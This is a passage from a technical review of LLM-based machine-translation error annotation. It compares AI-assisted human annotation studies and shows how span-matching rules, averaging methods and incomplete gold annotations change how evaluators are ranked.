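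As a partial check, Lu and colleagues compared the LLMs' verdicts with scores from CometKiwi, a separately trained metric that scores a translation without a reference. Six of the eight LLMs approved at least 93% of the corrections that CometKiwi scored as improvements. But depending on the model, 20% to 43% of the corrections they approved were not improvements according to CometKiwi. This pattern could reflect either a bias towards their own work or a general tendency to approve too much.

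The LLM judge is fairly easy to replace. The method ranked segments about as well with CometKiwi as the judge, so it doesn't depend on an LLM judging its own output. Using CometKiwi also saves some computation, which matters because the full procedure makes the LLM write about three times as much text as GEMBA-MQM does. But no person judged whether the corrected translations were better, so the evidence that these annotations improve anything comes entirely from automatic metrics.

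It is also unclear whether the filter would help a current model. Popov and colleagues left MQM-APE out of their comparison because its workflow was so different from the others. The nearest thing they tried, letting GPT-5.4 review and edit its own list of errors, barely helped.

### Drafts for human annotators

A person can also judge the annotations by using them. An LLM marks the errors first, and a human annotator then deletes, changes and adds marks. False alarms do less harm in this arrangement, since deleting a wrong mark is quicker than searching a whole text for a missed error. Almaghout and colleagues conclude that LLMs can't yet replace human evaluators, but consider combining the two the most promising option.

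In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tried this with ESA. GPT-4, given a version of GEMBA's prompt, marked error spans and their severities in English–German translations from WMT 2023. Professional translators then edited the marks and scored each segment without seeing a score from GPT-4.

| | Unassisted ESA | ESA with GPT-4's draft | GPT-4's draft alone |
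|---|---|---|---|
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 | 1.51 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 | – |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 | – |
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 | – |

The time per marked error fell by more than half, mainly because GPT-4 had already marked most of the errors. The time per segment, which is what an employer pays for, fell by only 10%. The larger number of errors also does not prove that the assisted annotations are better. In the original ESA study, Kocmi and colleagues had a second group annotate the same translations without help, and that group marked 1.00 error per segment. More than a third of the apparent increase could therefore come from comparing the assisted annotators with a group that marked unusually few errors.

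The scores are better evidence because the annotators chose them themselves. With assistance, the correlation between two annotators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. When annotators repeated some of their work two months later, their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.49 with assistance and 0.22 without. The assisted scores also agreed better with WMT's MQM annotations, which people had made without a draft. Seeing the same draft would make annotators' scores more alike even if the draft were bad, but it doesn't explain the better agreement with WMT's annotations.

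The larger saving comes from not showing annotators every segment. GPT-4 found no errors in 24% of the segments, and annotators added none to almost nine in ten of these. If Zouhar and colleagues had skipped the whole 24% and given each segment a perfect score, the budget would have been 24% smaller and only one comparison between two translation systems would have come out differently. They take the result as a sign that GPT-4 missed few errors, though annotators may also look less carefully at a segment with no errors already marked.

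Drafts can also favour particular translation systems. Both GPT-4's draft and the assisted annotators ranked GPT-4's translations first, whereas WMT's MQM annotators had ranked the human translation first. Zouhar and colleagues suggest using two different LLMs for the drafts. They also advise against using assisted annotations to evaluate automatic metrics, because the metric that wrote the draft would have an advantage.

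### Revising MQM annotations

At Google, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional MQM annotators existing annotations to revise. Some were the annotator's own, some were a colleague's, and some came from GEMBA-MQM or a trained version of AutoMQM. The annotators were not told which was which. The texts were news from WMT 2023, and the figures are percentages of the errors in the existing annotation:

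| Language pair | Whose annotation | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | Own | 10.9 | 7.8 | 81.3 | 30.1 |
| Chinese–English | Colleague's | 25.3 | 12.8 | 61.9 | 59.2 |
| Chinese–English | Automatic | 28.7 | 23.3 | 48.0 | 173.8 |
| English–German | Own | 10.2 | 6.4 | 83.4 | 41.0 |
| English–German | Colleague's | 20.9 | 11.7 | 67.3 | 54.6 |
| English–German | Automatic | 24.9 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 202.1 |

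The annotators deleted automatic marks only slightly more often than a colleague's, but they changed about twice as many. They also added far more marks to the automatic annotations, because people had originally marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4 marked over three times as many errors as the unassisted annotators. Whether an LLM seems to mark too many errors or too few evidently depends a great deal on the annotators who receive its draft.

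Even when revising their own work, annotators added 30% to 41% more error annotations. A single careful pass by a professional therefore misses many errors, and Riley and colleagues see the chance to find them as the main benefit of revision.

To find out whether automatic drafts made annotations better, they compared annotators' work with annotations that two other people had produced, one revising the other's. The F1 values count characters, with half credit for a wrong severity:

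| How the annotator worked | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 33.2 | 36.8 |
| Revising own annotation | 34.8 | 41.2 |
| Revising an automatic draft | 37.5 | 42.8 |

No LLM had contributed to the annotations used for comparison, so a shared draft can't have inflated these results. When the comparison was instead with annotations that people had revised themselves, automatic drafts gave a smaller gain for English–German (from 38.4 to 40.1) and none for Chinese–English.

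Riley and colleagues conclude that automatic drafts improve human annotation without extra human effort. Their design doesn't quite establish this, because the people who revised the drafts had already annotated the same translations from scratch. Familiarity with the texts may explain some of the improvement and some of the time saved, which was only 12% for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German.

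### Whether people accept what they are shown

One objection to draft annotations is that annotators will approve them without much thought, especially if they are paid by the piece. This is called anchoring or automation bias. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found it in crowdworkers who saw an LLM's suggestions while labelling ambiguous texts, but left open whether experts would be more resistant.

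Zouhar and colleagues tested whether annotators given a draft would overlook errors it did not mark, by planting such errors in the translations. In one case they changed "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" to "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The draft marked "He", which was a real mistake, but not the planted words. Annotators with a draft marked 71% of the planted errors, compared with 56% for those without one, so the drafts did not stop people from looking elsewhere.

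The annotators' scores are less reassuring. Unassisted annotators scored the damaged translation lower than the intact one in 86% of cases, but assisted annotators did so in only 76%. The nonsense about squirrels is also an easy test, because a fluent mistranslation such as "take" in the medicine sentence would be much harder to notice in text left unmarked in the draft.

People showed no sign of becoming complacent. They edited as many marks at the end of the job as at the beginning. They also reacted to bad drafts, accepting 84% of GPT-4's marks just before a text with a planted error and 73% just after it.

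Riley and colleagues tested for the opposite mistake, in which annotators accept a false alarm. They randomly picked one or two words that none of three annotators had marked, labelled them as a major error of a random category, and mixed these false marks with real ones. They expected annotators to keep almost none of the false marks.

For Chinese–English, the annotators deleted 82.3% of the planted marks, changed 4.9% and left 12.8% untouched. For English–German, they deleted 70.8%, changed 4.4% and left 24.8% untouched.

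A few annotators were responsible for many of the false errors that were kept. One English–German annotator kept 78.8% of the false errors, while the median annotator kept 13.5% for English–German and 8.8% for Chinese–English. Most professionals therefore do check the annotations they are given, but a project that hires an annotator who rarely rejects errors could end up with hundreds of false ones that a human has supposedly verified. An LLM's own false errors are probably more convincing than random words with random labels, so annotators may accept more of them.

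The ORBIT study of human–LLM collaboration, which Popov and colleagues call exploratory, had no planted errors, but it shows how far experts moved towards the evaluator's opinion. After they read merged ORBIT's reports, the average accuracy score they gave fell from 76.6 to 72.3, about a quarter of the way to ORBIT's own average of 60.2. Only 0.11 of the 1.44 extra errors they marked per translation were major, so the reports mostly led them to mark smaller errors.

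The order of work may also matter, since the experts who had the report from the start marked fewer errors than those who read it after annotating on their own. The two groups were different people, so the order may not be the cause. But if experts simply copied the report, the group that started with it should have come closer to its error count.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), on a different annotation task, deliberately showed people the LLM's answers only after they had made their own initial judgements. This protects their independence, but it can't save time because they do the whole job before getting any help. Drafts shown at the start can save time, but someone then needs to watch for annotators who approve everything. The evaluation platform in *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) offers AI drafts for ESA together with attention checks.

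## How matching rules and human disagreement change the verdict

In the ORBIT study, LLMs marked errors about as well as an expert. In WMT's 2025 competition, people scored more than twice as high as the LLMs on most language pairs. The studies used different models, prompts and languages, and they also had different rules for matching errors. ORBIT credited an evaluator with finding an error if its mark overlapped the gold span by even one character, while WMT counted the characters the two annotations shared. Both relied on human annotations that miss many real errors. Either the matching rule or the missing errors can determine whether an evaluator looks as good as a person.

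### When two spans match

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, compared the rules that researchers use to decide whether a marked span matches a gold span. In their version, a mark can pair with only one gold span, and a gold span with only one mark. If several pairings are possible, they take the one with the highest F1. The rules are:

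- Exact match: the two spans must start and end at the same characters.
- Any overlap: the two spans must share at least one character (or some higher minimum).
- Partial credit: the two spans must share at least one character, and the credit depends on how much they share.

Under exact match and any overlap, a pair either counts or doesn't:

precision = matched pairs / marks

recall = matched pairs / gold errors

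Under partial credit, each matched pair contributes a fraction:

precision = sum of (shared characters / length of the mark) / number of marks

recall = sum of (shared characters / length of the gold span) / number of gold errors

WMT's 2025 rule compares characters without pairing errors. Precision is the share of marked characters that are also in the gold annotation, and recall is the share of gold characters that are also marked.

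Take the faulty translation "The doctor advised him to take the medicine immediately. He followed the advice and after two week he felt better." Suppose the gold errors are "take" and "week", and an evaluator marks "to take the medicine" and "week".

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Any overlap | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Partial credit | 60 | 100 | 75 |
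| Character count | 33 | 100 | 50 |

In the marked phrase "to take the medicine", only "take" is in the gold annotations. That is 4 of 20 characters, so under partial credit the mark has 20% precision. The other mark, "week", has 100%, and the average of the two is 60%. If precision is calculated over all marked characters instead, it is 8 out of 24, or about 33%.

Counting characters gives long errors more weight than short ones. Suppose the gold errors are a wrong verb of 4 characters and an awkward phrase of 20, and the evaluator finds only the phrase. Its recall is 83% by characters but 50% by errors, and the verb it missed may reverse the doctor's advice. In MQM and ESA, an error's severity does not depend on its length, so Perrella and colleagues argue that a measure based on those schemes should treat long and short errors alike.

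The character count also doesn't reflect the number of errors. In one of Perrella and colleagues' examples, the gold errors are the words "The", "quick" and "fox". An evaluator that marked each of the 11 letters as a separate error would get a perfect F1, although its MQM penalty would be far too high. Pairing spans one to one prevents this, but an evaluator that marks two neighbouring errors as one long span then gets credit for only one of them. Perrella and colleagues concede that neither approach is always better.

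*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) matches spans by the overlap coefficient, which is the number of shared characters divided by the length of the shorter span. In one of its examples, a human span of 60 characters and another of 40 share 34. The coefficient is 0.85, which counts as a match at a threshold of 0.8, even though the shorter span covers little more than half of the longer one. The coefficient is 1 whenever one span contains the other, so "to take the medicine" would count as a perfect match for "take". *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) instead follows WMT's 2025 character count. Because the rules differ, F1 scores from these studies can't be compared with one another.

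### Averaging over segments

Researchers also have to combine the results for many segments. Micro-averaging pools all the errors in the test set and computes one F1. Macro-averaging computes an F1 for each segment and averages the scores.

Macro- and micro-averaged F1 differ most when many segments contain no errors. An evaluator that marks nothing gets an F1 of 100 on each segment with no gold errors and 0 on each segment with errors. If 6 of 10 segments are error-free, its macro-averaged F1 is 60, the mean of its segment scores. Its micro-averaged F1 is 0 because it found none of the errors.

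Such test sets are common. In WMT's MQM data from 2022 to 2025, the share of translations with no marked errors ranges from 19% for Chinese–English in 2023 to 77% for English–Spanish in 2024. On the English–Spanish data, a program that always returned an empty list of errors would have a macro-averaged F1 of 77, far above the highest micro-averaged F1 that any real evaluator or second human annotator has achieved.

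### Tests with deliberately bad evaluators

Nobody knows the true ranking of LLM evaluators, so researchers can't check a measure against it. Perrella and colleagues instead took real annotations and deliberately made them worse. If the score goes up, the measure is flawed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS-120B produced the annotations on WMT's MQM data from 2022 to 2024.

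One test lengthened every mark by adding characters on both sides. When any overlap counted as a match, F1 rose because longer marks touch more gold spans. Under exact match, F1 dropped almost to zero after a few extra characters, which makes the rule harsh for a task in which people often disagree about where an error begins and ends. Under partial credit, F1 fell as the marks grew longer.

In another test, Perrella and colleagues deleted marks at random. Micro-averaged F1 fell, as it should, but macro-averaged F1 rose. The deletions left more segments without marks, and many of those segments had no gold errors. They then deleted the mark in every segment where the evaluator had found just one error, and macro-averaged F1 rose further.

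They recommend partial credit with micro-averaging. Their tests are good evidence against the any-overlap rule and against macro-averaging, both of which give higher scores to worse annotations. The tests are weaker evidence that partial credit ranks good evaluators correctly, since it only had to pass two of them.

Partial credit in its basic form also gives a missing comma as much weight as a reversed medical instruction. WMT (2026) adopted partial credit, with micro-averaging, as the main measure for its 2026 competition, but counted a minor error as a quarter of a major one. In the medicine text, an evaluator that finds only one of the two errors has a recall of 50% without these weights. With them, its recall is 20% if it finds only the minor error, "week", and 80% if it finds only the major one, "take".

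The choice of rule also affects how people build evaluators. Alamr and colleagues found that widening GPT-5.5's marks in their Arabic system added 0.90 points to the competition's score, which uses character overlap, but only 0.19 points under partial credit with micro-averaging. The wider marks covered more of the gold spans but were individually less precise. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the scoring rule. Two other steps in the system, adding marks that several models agree on and joining fragments, helped under both rules.

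### A different ranking for WMT 2025

Perrella and colleagues applied all these measures to the MQM part of WMT's 2025 competition, which covers English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. They added their own four LLMs, prompted without examples or reference translations, for a total of 13 evaluators. The table shows how some of them ranked:

| Evaluator | Exact match, micro | Any overlap, micro | Partial credit, micro | Character count, micro | Partial credit, macro |
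|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| GemSpanEval, without references | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 11 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Yeom and colleagues' second entry | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Phrase's AutoLQA41 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 1 |

AutoLQA41 ranked last on three of the measures and first on another. Its recall was only 5.8%, but macro-averaging raised its score for leaving segments unmarked. Yeom and colleagues' second entry ranked 1st under exact match but 12th by character count. It marked few errors (under partial credit, its precision was 37.3% and its recall 12.0%), but evidently often got the boundaries of those exactly right.

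GemSpanEval's reference-free version is the only evaluator here that does well throughout. Under the recommended measure, Qwen3 235B came first with an F1 of only 22.4, and the next four evaluators scored between 18 and 21. With scores this close, a small change in the matching rule can easily reorder the evaluators.

The ranking on the competition's 14 ESA pairs also changed. GemSpanEval had led the other entrants by character count but came seventh of nine under partial credit, with 9.8. Yeom and colleagues' two entries led under partial credit, with 15.2 and 13.5. They had also led under macro-averaging, but that result alone would have been suspicious.

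The recount makes it unclear whether GemSpanEval marks too little or too much. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* reports an average precision of 29.6% and recall of 6.9% on the ten ordinary language pairs, which suggests that it marked very little. Perrella and colleagues get a precision of 5.9% and a recall of 33.5% on all 14 pairs, as if it marked far too much. A different matching rule and four more pairs seem unlikely to reverse the result so completely, so precision and recall may have been swapped in the earlier figures. The newer figures look more plausible because xCOMET shows the same pattern in them. A swap wouldn't affect F1, but it would change the advice to an editor. If the recount is right, most of GemSpanEval's marks match no gold error, and it still misses about two thirds of what the annotators marked.

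### People and LLMs under the same rule

To see how far LLMs are from people, Perrella and colleagues used WMT translations that three different people had annotated under MQM. One set of annotations served as gold, and the other two were scored in the same way as the LLMs. These are the F1 values under partial credit with micro-averaging:

| Evaluator | English–German, 2022 | English–Chinese, 2022 | English–German, 2023 | Chinese–English, 2023 |
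|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, set A | 43.6 | 27.5 | 36.7 | 39.8 |
| People, set B | 41.3 | 30.0 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 | 26.5 | 32.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.4 | 29.9 | 30.8 | 39.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 27.9 | 35.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 24.9 | 34.0 |

For English–German, people did 10 to 12 points better than the best LLM in 2022. For the other two language pairs, the best LLM was about level with people.

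On the 2023 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks were about as accurate as people's, but it fell behind because it missed more errors. Its precision was 38.9% for English–German, against 38.0% and 39.0% for people, and 48.8% for Chinese–English, against 40.2% and 44.6%. Its recall was about 6 to 10 points lower than people's. Better prompts might close some of this gap, since Perrella and colleagues gave the models no annotated examples, and two good examples raised recall considerably in the ORBIT study.

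Proietti and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison for scores, using much of the same data, and found that automatic metrics performed as well as people or better. Perrella and colleagues suggest that part of the difference between the score and span results comes from mistakes that cancel out in a score but not in the spans.

Perrella and colleagues left out WMT's 2025 ESA data because many of the translations have two annotations that may come from the same person. People usually agree with their own earlier annotations more than a colleague would. The second annotator's lead in the 2025 competition may therefore be too large, and so may the human agreement that Almaghout and colleagues measured on the same data. Perrella and colleagues don't estimate by how much.

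### ORBIT under partial credit

ORBIT's claim to match an expert rests on any overlap, the rule that rewards long marks. Popov and colleagues also tried partial credit, and the result was less favourable. The table compares the third expert with single-call ORBIT on three models. (The partial-credit figures for the expert and GPT-5.4 follow from the drops that the paper reports.)

| Evaluator | F1, any overlap | Precision, partial credit | Recall, partial credit | F1, partial credit |
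|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 45.5 | 38.6 | 41.9 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9 | 36.9 | 42.8 | 39.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3 | 30.6 | 45.9 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 26.7 | 49.9 | 34.8 |

All three models scored higher than the expert under any overlap but lower under partial credit. Gemini's deficit of 0.6 points is too small to matter, but GPT-5.4 went from best to worst. Merged ORBIT also lost mainly precision. If its losses were in the same range as the single-call versions' losses, its F1 would be between 36 and 41, which could be slightly better or clearly worse than the expert's.

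The models lose precision because their marks are too long. Dividing precision under partial credit by precision under any overlap roughly estimates how much of a matching mark lies inside the gold span. That share is about 87% for the expert, 72% for Gemini, 65% for Claude and 58% for GPT-5.4.

Highlighting too many words matters less for an editor than for a program that treats every highlighted word as wrong. An editor who sees "to take the medicine" highlighted will find the wrong verb almost as fast as with "take" alone, but the program would count the other three words as errors.

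Popov and colleagues object that partial credit can be unfair when an LLM and an expert notice the same error but mark different amounts of text, so they had GPT-5.4 pair up annotations that described the same error, whatever their boundaries. With this matching, the third expert had an F1 of 53.1, the single-call versions had 51.7 to 54.1, and merged ORBIT had 56.4. This supports the original claim, though GPT-5.4's own annotations were among those it judged, and it may be biased towards the way LLMs describe errors.

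Matching rules can also include severity. ORBIT's main figures don't account for it, but Popov and colleagues tried a stricter count, in which the evaluator had to rate the error at least 3 on the five-level scale, one level below major. The third expert's recall of major errors fell from 65.3% to 54.0%, GPT-5.4's fell from 74.7% to 61.3%, and Claude's and Gemini's fell to 56.8%. All three models had higher recall than the expert under this count, so their advantage on major errors does not come from ignoring severity, though the count still accepted any overlap as a match.

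ORBIT seems to notice errors about as well as an expert, at least in English–Russian, but it is worse at marking exactly where they are. On WMT's MQM data, ORBIT with a single call beat a second annotator by 3.5 points for English–German and 7.1 for Chinese–English when any overlap counted as a match. GPT-5.4 lost 8.6 points relative to the expert when the matching rule changed, and a loss of that size would erase both leads.

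### Errors missing from the gold annotations

A stricter matching rule can't help if the gold annotations are incomplete. The English–Russian translations in the ORBIT study already had annotations from WMT, whose annotators had worked much faster than the study's experts. Measured against the experts, WMT's annotators had a precision of 61.9% but a recall of only 12.3%, meaning they found about one in eight of the errors that the experts marked. WMT annotations usually serve as gold, yet their F1 of 20.5 is lower than the 24.3 that xCOMET, an evaluator widely considered outdated, scored by the same measure on the same translations.

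WMT's annotators seem to have marked mostly the errors that are hardest to dispute. Their precision was well above the third expert's 44.3%, although the experts were better qualified and took far longer. Marking only the most obvious errors raises precision because other annotators will usually have marked them too.

The ORBIT study also included assessors, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but were not required to have translation training. They took a median of five minutes per translation, while the experts took 14. When GPT-5.4 did the pairing, 55% of the assessors' marks described an error that an expert had also marked, compared with 52% for the third expert. This suggests that people without professional training can produce reliable marks if they have a few minutes and clear guidelines. It doesn't show that they are as good as experts, because precision doesn't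 count the errors they missed.

The earlier RATE study had the same imbalance between thorough and hurried annotators. WMT's annotations contained only a fifth of the errors that RATE's translators marked, but Popov and colleagues found that the translators' marks overlapped with 90% of the errors in WMT's annotations. The choice of gold annotations also changed the automatic evaluators' scores. xCOMET and GPT-4o with GEMBA-MQM's prompt covered 81% to 85% of the errors marked by WMT's annotators, but only 36% to 49% of those marked by the more careful ESA group. All these percentages count any overlap as a match, so they favour whoever marks the most text. Some of the 90% is probably coincidence, since RATE's translators marked many more errors.

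When gold annotations miss real errors, an evaluator's measured precision falls. Suppose a set of translations contains 100 real errors, and the gold annotations include only 12 of them. An evaluator finds 60 of the 100 and marks nothing else. If it is equally likely to find any error, it will find about 7 of the 12 gold ones. Its measured recall is about 60%, which is right, but its measured precision is about 12% instead of 100%, because the other 53 correct marks count as false alarms. Its F1 is about 20. Even an evaluator that found all 100 errors and marked nothing else would get an F1 of only about 21.

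Single-call ORBIT's results on WMT's English–Italian ESA data look almost exactly like this, with a recall of 60.1%, a precision of 11.6% and an F1 of 19.4. But an evaluator that found the same gold errors and made up all its other marks would get the same scores. Recall is more informative because it doesn't penalize an evaluator for marking real errors that are missing from the gold annotations, but an evaluator could maximize it by marking everything.

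Perrella and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Across the nine entries and baselines in the 2025 competition, average precision was 21.6% on the MQM data and 10.2% on the ESA data, while average recall was 17.0% on MQM and 20.6% on ESA. The MQM annotators marked 2.2 errors per translation and the ESA annotators 1.3. However, the two datasets cover different language pairs, so the annotation scheme may not be the only cause of these differences.

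Incomplete gold annotations also affect how LLMs compare with human annotators. A second annotator working under the same time pressure will also mark few errors, so few of their marks will look false. A more thorough LLM may score worse than this annotator because the real errors it marks count as false when they are missing from the gold annotations.

### Why people's agreement is not a ceiling

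Popov and colleagues call agreement between people a reference point, not a hard ceiling, so an evaluator with a higher F1 isn't necessarily benefiting from a flaw in the test. A simple calculation supports this view.

Suppose a text has ten real errors and two careful annotators each find five of them, roughly at random, with no false alarms. On average they will share two or three, so measured against the other, each has a precision and recall of about 50% and an F1 of about 50. An evaluator that finds all ten errors has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100% against either annotator, and its F1 of 67 is higher than the annotators' because it finds the errors each of them missed.

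An evaluator can also agree with the gold annotations more than human annotators agree with each other without being better than they are, by reproducing the habits of the people who made the gold annotations. To find out whether it is better, someone has to look at the marks that don't match and decide whether they are real errors.

### Better gold annotations

The most obvious remedy is to have several people annotate each translation, but researchers still have to decide how to combine the annotations. In the ORBIT study, the two experts who made the gold annotations each marked a little over five errors per translation. If they agreed with each other about as well as the third expert agreed with them, they shared two or three errors and marked about eight distinct errors in total. A translation could therefore have about two, five or eight gold errors, depending on whether researchers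 keep only the shared errors, use one expert's annotations or combine both experts' annotations.

Keeping only the errors that annotators agree on makes gold annotations more trustworthy but less complete. Keeping every error that any annotator marked fills gaps but also adds each annotator's false alarms and personal preferences. Popov and colleagues avoided the choice by using the two annotations separately. This makes the result depend less on one person's habits, but a real error that only one expert noticed still counts as false in one of the two comparisons. Most of the WMT 2026 data described in *In the Blind* has only one annotation per translated segment, so none of these methods can be used on it.

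A more thorough method is reconciliation, in which annotators discuss their disagreements and agree on one list of errors. They can add an error that only one of them noticed and drop one that they decide isn't an error. Popov and colleagues did this for ORBIT's example annotations but not for the 600 translations on which they tested ORBIT, where discussion would have made the already slow annotation even more expensive. Asking annotators to revise existing annotations is cheaper and also uncovers many missed errors.

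People also become more consistent when they see two translations of the same text side by side. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional MQM annotators work on news translations from WMT 2023, first one at a time and later in pairs. The same three people annotated each translation in both conditions. The researchers then looked at errors that occurred in two translations of the same source and checked whether an annotator had marked them the same way in both:

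| Language pair | Were the two translations shown together? | Same span marked, one at a time | Same span marked, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | Yes | 26.8% | 67.5% |
| English–German | Yes | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| Chinese–English | No | 26.8% | 46.9% |
| English–German | No | 45.6% | 63.5% |

When annotators marked Chinese–English translations one at a time, as is usual for gold annotations, they treated the same error consistently across two translations in only about a quarter of cases. An LLM that marked the error in both could be right once and wrong once according to the same annotator.

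Annotators who see both translations on the screen can easily mark an error in one and copy the mark to the other, so we should expect some improvement in consistency. But the lower half of the table shows that consistency also rose for translations that annotators had not seen together. Song and colleagues think that making comparisons sharpened the annotators' sense of what counts as an error. However, the side-by-side work took place in 2024 and the rest in 2023, so experience may have contributed.

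Annotators also found more major accuracy errors in the Chinese–English translations when they compared translations side by side. They had previously labelled some of these errors as terminology or style, but a check of 50 segments from one system found many that they had not marked before. Comparison is especially useful for finding an error that only one translation contains, but it may do little when both share the error, since annotators have no correct version to compare it with.

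Agreement between annotators improved much less. Song and colleagues measured it by whether annotators' marks favoured the same one of two translations. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German, both still low. Side-by-side annotation makes each annotator more consistent but does not settle disagreements about what counts as an error or how serious it is.

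WMT's gold annotations for 2026 come from a related method. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes how annotators see several translations of a document at once, mark major and minor errors in each, and score each translation in steps of five points, using detailed descriptions of what the scores mean. Song and colleagues' results make it plausible that these annotations are more consistent than those of 2025, but their study tested pairs of translations and used full MQM. Annotators who see more translations at once also have more text to read.

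Seeing two translations at once helped the human annotators find more errors, at least in Chinese–English, but it made Gemini 3 Flash mark fewer. When Popov and colleagues gave the model this layout, its precision rose from 49.1% to 53.7% and its recall fell from 38.9% to 32.5%.

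## Whether the labels show where a translation model is weak

Developers want to know what a translation model gets wrong most often, so that they can fix the cause. They can add up the annotations from many segments to get an error profile, which shows how many errors the model makes in each category and severity, usually per segment or per thousand words. They can also split the profile by domain and language. If most omissions occur in long literary paragraphs, the model may need more training on long texts. If most major errors are wrong terms in medical texts, a glossary could be an easier fix.

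Error profiles from human annotators can show where a model is weak. In *SiniticMTError* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025), native speakers annotated one small model's translations from English into Mandarin and Cantonese. They marked 1.93 errors per sentence in Mandarin, most often mistranslations, omissions and grammar errors, and 6.38 in Cantonese. Stricter annotators may account for some of the gap, but a threefold difference is a good reason to work on the Cantonese first.

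A profile gives little information about rare errors. In the ORBIT study, the two experts who made the gold annotations together marked 10.6 errors per English–Russian translation, of which 6.1 were fluency errors and 2.3 were mistranslations. They marked only 0.01 omissions per translation, or about six in all 600 translations, which is too few to determine which of 14 translation systems leaves out the most.

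### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that don't

More data reduces the effect of chance. If a model makes 10 omissions per 100 segments on average, a sample of 100 segments will usually contain between 7 and 13, which is within 30% of the average. A sample of 10,000 will usually contain between 970 and 1,030, which is within 3%. An evaluator's random errors also matter less in a large sample, provided they are equally common in both directions, for example if it mistakes omissions for mistranslations as often as it mistakes mistranslations for omissions.

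An evaluator's mistakes don't cancel out when they go mostly in one direction. An evaluator that misses seven in ten omissions will miss about the same share in a large sample as in a small one, even if it misses them at random. A larger sample only gives the developer a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The LLMs that accepted Standard Arabic in place of Egyptian are an extreme case, since a profile based on a million of their annotations would still not show the problem.

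If developers know an evaluator's precision and recall for a category, they can correct for this. Suppose it marks 50 omissions, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.3. Then 50 × 0.6 = 30 of the marks are right, and these 30 are only three tenths of all the omissions, so the true number is about 30 / 0.3 = 100. In general:

estimated errors = marked errors × precision / recall

Some invented figures show how much the correction can change a profile:

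| Category | Marked | Precision | Recall | Estimated true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward style | 120 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 40 |
| Mistranslation | 90 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 60 |
| Omission | 50 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100 |

The raw counts suggest that style is the model's main weakness and omission the least of its problems. The corrected counts reverse the order.

Precision and recall have to be measured on a human-annotated sample, and here a mark counts as correct only if its category is also correct. The sample must be fairly large. If it contains 100 omissions and the evaluator finds 30 of them, its real recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.39, so the estimate of 100 omissions could be anything from 77 to 143. With only 20 omissions in the sample, the range is roughly 60 to 300.

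The formula also leaves out errors that the human annotators missed, because it estimates how many errors those annotators would have marked. Suppose they mark only half of the 100 omissions. Then only 15 of the evaluator's 50 marks match theirs, so its measured precision is 0.3, its recall is still 0.3, and the formula gives 50.

### Comparing two models with the same evaluator

Many developers only need to know whether a new version of their model is better than the old one. An evaluator with known faults is often good enough for that, because its faults affect both versions.

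Suppose retraining halves the number of omissions, from 100 to 50. The evaluator still finds three tenths of them, which is now 15, and still raises the same 20 false alarms, so its total falls from 50 marks to 35. This 30% drop correctly indicates an improvement but understates the real drop of 50%.

Correcting the new count with the old precision gives 35 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 70, which is also wrong, because precision fell when the real errors became fewer and the false alarms stayed the same. Subtracting the false alarms first works better, giving (35 − 20) / 0.3 = 50. So a precision measured on one translation model doesn't necessarily apply to another, even if the evaluator behaves the same way on both.

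This makes it safer to compare two models' omissions than to compare one model's omissions with its mistranslations. But the comparison fails if the evaluator's recall or false alarms differ between the models. Suppose model A makes 50 omissions, mostly whole sentences, and the evaluator detects 60% of them. Model B makes 100, mostly single words such as "not", and the evaluator detects 20%. Ignoring false alarms, the evaluator marks 30 omissions for A and 20 for B, so B appears to make fewer omissions when it actually makes twice as many.

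An evaluator may also be lenient towards translations by the same or a related LLM. Domhan and Zhu's analysis in *Same evaluation, more tokens* suggests that an evaluator marks different errors when it gets a sentence than when it gets a whole document, though ideally it would mark the same ones. Both models should therefore translate the same source texts, and the evaluator should see them in segments of the same size. Comparisons between languages are harder to correct, since an evaluator's recall for Thai may be very different from its recall for German.

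### Agreement on each category

Almaghout and colleagues measured how well their four LLMs agreed with people on each label. An LLM's mark counted as a match if it overlapped a human mark by at least one character and had the same category (or, in the last two rows, the same severity). The table shows F1 on the WMT 2023 data and on their web pages in 70 language pairs. "Best LLM" is whichever of the four scored highest on that row, so the results don't all come from one model.

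| Label | WMT 2023, people | WMT 2023, best LLM | Web pages, people | Web pages, best LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 37 | 37 | 29 | 30 |
| Omission | 36 | 30 | 24 | 20 |
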